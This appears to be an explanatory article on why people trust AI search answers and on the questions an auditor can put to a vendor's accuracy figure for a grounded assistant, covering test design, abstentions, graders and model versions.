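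People trust AI answers much more often than they check them. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) describes a survey in nine countries in which 57% of people had seen AI-generated search answers in the previous week. Of those who used AI for factual questions, 75% trusted the answers. Speed and ease were reasons for 64%, while 21% used AI because they considered its information more reliable than other sources'. For people who use AI to save time, opening three links to check an answer removes much of the benefit.

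Citations also seem to raise trust just by being present. Agnoli and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Ding and colleagues, in which people trusted a model's answers more when they included citations. Readers who don't open the links can't tell good citations from bad ones, so wrong citations presumably raise trust too. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) reports a survey that ties trust in AI answers to the news brands they cite. Conversely, 42% of UK adults told the BBC that errors in an AI summary would lower their trust in the original news source.

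### Questions to ask about a reliability figure

Suppose a vendor advertises a grounded assistant as 98% accurate. An auditor should first ask for the test questions. If the vendor wrote them from its own help pages, every question has an answer in the collection, but some customers' questions won't. The choice of questions can greatly affect the result. In the EBU study, 9% of responses about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 48% of those about the trade war.

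A product's reliability figure needs a baseline, such as the same model's score without retrieval. A buyer that already has an ordinary search engine would also want to know how accurately its staff answer the same questions using that engine.

Abstentions can change a reported accuracy figure more than anything else. Suppose a vendor reports 98% accuracy on a 500-question test, but the assistant declined 200 of the questions and the vendor counted only the rest. The assistant then answered 294 questions correctly, or 59% of the full test. That might be acceptable to a law firm that would rather get no answer than a wrong one, but the firm should see both percentages. It should also ask whether the declined questions were the difficult ones it wanted help with.

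An auditor should also check who graded the answers and what they counted as an error. A grader who checks only that links work will pass an answer that cites a real case, such as *Brown v. Board of Education*, for a claim it doesn't support. If a model did the grading, the auditor should ask what share of the bad answers it caught in a sample that people also checked. The auditor should also ask whether the grader had something to gain, as vendors do when they test their own products and publishers do when they test assistants that compete for their readers. The simplest safeguard is to obtain the graded answers and regrade 50 of them.

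Finally, the auditor needs the exact model version, its settings and the test date, because a product can change while keeping the same name. Between October and February, the change from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3 made AI Overviews more accurate but less well supported. A customer can have the contract require a retest whenever the model changes, and can keep a private set of questions with verified answers to run the day a new version arrives.
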